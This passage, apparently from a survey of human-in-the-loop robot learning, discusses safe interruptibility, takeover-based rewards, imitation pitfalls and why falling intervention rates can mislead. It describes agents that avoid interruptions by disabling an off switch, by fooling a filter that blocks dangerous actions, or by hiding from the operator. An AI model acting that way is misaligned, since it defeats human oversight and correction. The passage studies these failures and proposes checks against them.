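Here $I(s)$ specifies where interruptions occur, and $\theta$ sets how reliably the robot obeys them. The value of $\theta$ rises slowly towards 1, so that early interruptions don't prevent the robot from exploring. A robot is safely interruptible if its own policy still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task.

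Whether this happens depends on how the critic values the next state. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, uses the best action available there, while Sarsa, another classic, uses the action that was actually executed:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{executed}})$$

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning in a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The robot can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or move back and forth between the states and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2. But if, at least half the time, an interruption in the second state forces the robot to take an action that earns 0, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state and avoid the interruptions. Q-learning still learns to move, because its target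 uses the value of the best action even when an interruption will prevent the robot from taking it.

Sarsa becomes safe too with a small change to its target, which must use an action drawn from the robot's own policy even if someone else chose the executed action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several robots learning together.

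The dividing line between these algorithms depends on which next action the training target assumes. Later researchers wondered whether it separated off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, from on-policy ones, such as Sarsa. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that it does not, since the safe version of Sarsa is on-policy.

| Next action in the target | Example | Long-run response to takeovers |
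|---|---|---|
| The best action by current estimates | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| An action from the robot's own policy | Safe version of Sarsa | Ignores them |
| The action actually executed | Sarsa | Can avoid states where they reduce its reward |
| None, because training compares whole policies by total reward | Evolution strategies | Can avoid such states and also the actions that trigger takeovers |

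Langlois and Everitt distinguish between two ways a robot can avoid takeovers. It can steer towards situations where takeovers are less likely, for example by disabling its off switch, or it can choose actions that don't trigger them. They cite a real case of the second kind from earlier work by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent found inputs that fooled a learned filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

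Most of the recent robot systems fall into the second row of the table. The critic in OHP-RL, for example, samples the next action from the robot's own policy even if a person controlled that step. In the peg episode, the recorded return from step 5, where the arm jams the peg, is 0.66 because the person rescues it. If the policy would have kept pressing down until time ran out, a perfectly trained critic of this kind would value jamming at 0. RECAP's value network predicts recorded returns, which include the person's help, so it is closer to the third row.

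These results assume unlimited practice, and the main proofs also assume a finite number of states. A critic trained on little data can still overvalue a mistake because a human rescue followed it, as the overestimates in HIL-SERL suggest.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the task reward is correct and separate from the interruptions. RLIF deliberately breaks that assumption by including a −1 for each takeover in the reward, so even Q-learning would learn to avoid takeovers. That is useful if the robot avoids them by making fewer mistakes, but it would get the same reward for avoiding them by moving out of the operator's sight.

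A robot shouldn't always ignore changes to its actions, either. Langlois and Everitt note that the algorithms that ignore takeovers also ignore damage to the robot's own motors, since both appear as a difference between the chosen action and the executed one.

### Resembling the operator pays

Other labels score the robot by how closely its actions match the person's, so the score depends on how the software measures the match. HACO's cosine cost compares the directions of the two action vectors and ignores their size. If the person brakes with full force and the car proposes a tenth of that force, the cost is 0. At 20 metres per second, full braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in 25 metres, while braking a tenth as hard takes 250 metres.

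This failure is derived from the formula, and Li and colleagues don't report it. HACO's other critic can still learn that the person's harder braking was better, so the takeover cost alone doesn't determine how the policy behaves.

Measuring the full distance between the actions would catch weak braking, but it can rate a crash as a better match than a safe turn. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the person steers left by 0.5. Steering right by 0.5 would also be safe, but its distance from the person's action is 1, while driving straight into the obstacle has a distance of only 0.5.

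Even a policy that closely matches the operators' corrections can copy habits that have little to do with the task. Li and colleagues noticed that their operators usually slowed the car down to rescue it. The trained car drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, although nobody had asked it to. In *ROVE*, the hesitation of the people operating the humanoid had a similar effect on the policy that copied them.

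A policy can also learn to predict the right action from the wrong cue, so giving it more information can make it worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a driving policy whose input includes the brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy can predict most of the braking from the light and may never learn to look for pedestrians. It matches the recorded data very well but fails when it must start braking without that cue.

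Takeovers should help with this because they include moments when the misleading cue is absent. If the robot car fails to brake, the light is off when the person takes over, so the log now contains an example of braking without the light. But if the person brakes for ten steps, the light is on for the last nine, and plain imitation weights all ten equally. Giving the first step more weight would emphasize the useful example, but people tend to be clumsiest in the first moments of a takeover, at least when controlling humanoids.

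*ROVE* describes a related problem with a robot that reports 50 measurements of its body joints and hands. With limited data for each task, the policy could rely on joint positions that happened to accompany an action. In the peg episode, the policy might learn to lift the arm when the elbow is at a certain angle, because it was at that angle each time the peg hit the rim. That cue would no longer work if someone moved the hole a few centimetres.

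*ROVE* hides or disturbs the joint measurements at random during training, so that the policy relies more on what the camera shows about the task's progress. The paper's main comparisons don't isolate the effect of this change. The change also has a drawback in tasks where joint positions matter, such as reaching around an obstacle that the camera can't see.

A value network can also overestimate progress because of how a scene looks. In *ROVE*, a critic trained only on robot data gave half-wiped whiteboards too high a value. Adding videos of people doing the task, including failed attempts, lowered these estimates and brought them closer to the true progress.

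The kind of correction also affects how much a policy is harmed by copying it. When operators in Mo and colleagues' sandbag test only moved the arm to safety, SiLRI's success rate stayed low for a long time, then rose sharply and later fell, while OHP-RL improved more steadily.

### What a falling intervention rate means

Researchers often present a falling intervention rate as a sign that the robot is improving. But the rate also depends on the person. If $e$ is the share of moments when the robot makes a mistake, $d$ is the share of mistakes the person acts on and $f$ is the share of good moments when they step in anyway, then takeovers begin at a rate of

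$$e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

If the robot makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the operator takes over for 90% of those mistakes and never needlessly, the takeover rate is 9%. If the operator gets tired and acts on only 30% of the mistakes, the rate drops to 3%, although the robot is no better. The rate would also be about 3% if the operator stayed attentive and the robot cut its mistakes to 3.3%.

A tired operator may miss mistakes. Peng and colleagues limited each session to an hour, with at least three hours of rest in between, and their method assumes that the operator pays attention throughout. Suppose instead that the operator lets more mistakes pass, so the intervention rate falls from 37% to 20% and the rate of unwanted actions that get through rises from 2% to 6%. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, the bound on the discounted number of unwanted actions rises from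 3.85 to 7. The safety guarantee is therefore weaker even though the operator intervenes less often.

Trust may have a similar effect, although the evidence from Zhu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues is mixed. A falling takeover rate is easier to interpret with a simulated operator whose standards stay fixed. In Luo and colleagues' pen-turning simulation, for example, takeovers became rarer as the success rate rose.

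PVP's driving experiments show that how often people take control during training can be a poor guide to how well the policy drives on its own. The table gives the share of training steps under human control and the success rate in tests without help.

| Version of PVP and control device | Intervention rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without TD learning, keyboard | 34% | 22% |
| With the task reward added, keyboard | 32% | 76% |
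| Standard, keyboard | 37% | 86% |
| Standard, steering wheel | 26% | 81% |
| Standard, gamepad | 19% | 92% |

Of the three keyboard versions, the standard one needed the most human control and performed best. The version without TD learning needed slightly less control but usually failed. The intervention rates are averages over whole training runs, so they don't show how intervention changed over time. Still, the small differences in these rates can't explain the difference in performance between 22% and 86%.

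The operator's habits also affect the results. Li and colleagues asked people supervising HACO to step in less often but keep control for longer. The success rate was 40%, compared with 83% when they stepped in more often but for less time. A change in the number or length of takeovers may therefore reflect new instructions to the operators rather than a better robot.

### Measures that separate the cases

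The most useful check is to test the robot without human help in situations it did not train on. Mo and colleagues track success, intervention rate and episode length during training, then measure success and completion time without an operator. HACO scored very low in that final test, which showed that its policy couldn't do the tasks alone.

To check whether the operator has changed, researchers can plant mistakes in the robot's behaviour and count how many the operator catches. Wang and colleagues' experiment used preset good and bad attempts in much the same way. Suppose an operator catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes at the start and 6 of 20 at the end, while the takeover rate falls from 9% to 3%. If there are no needless takeovers, dividing the takeover rate by the catch rate gives an estimated mistake rate of 10% both times, so the robot has not improved. Researchers can also bring back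 an old, frozen policy from time to time. If the operator corrects it less often than before, the operator's standards have shifted.

The next table shows how these measures could distinguish the cases. It follows from the mechanisms above and has not been tested as a whole.

| What is happening | Intervention rate | Success without help | Most useful further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot makes fewer mistakes | Falls | Rises | The operator still catches planted mistakes |
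| The operator misses more mistakes | Falls | Stays the same | The operator catches fewer planted mistakes |
| The robot avoids takeovers by doing little | Falls if the operator tolerates waiting | Stays low | Distance covered or progress per minute |
| The robot provokes takeovers | Stays high or rises | Stays low | Gap between success with and without help |
| The robot relies on misleading cues | May fall | Drops when the scene changes | Tests with objects or cameras moved |

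Success rates can also miss flaws in how a robot moves. In Mo and colleagues' bell task, a policy trained without the comparisons often moved sideways close to the bell instead of pressing from above, but four of the six methods they tested still succeeded at least 98% of the time. So someone has to check how the robot moved as well as whether it succeeded, ideally without knowing which method trained it.
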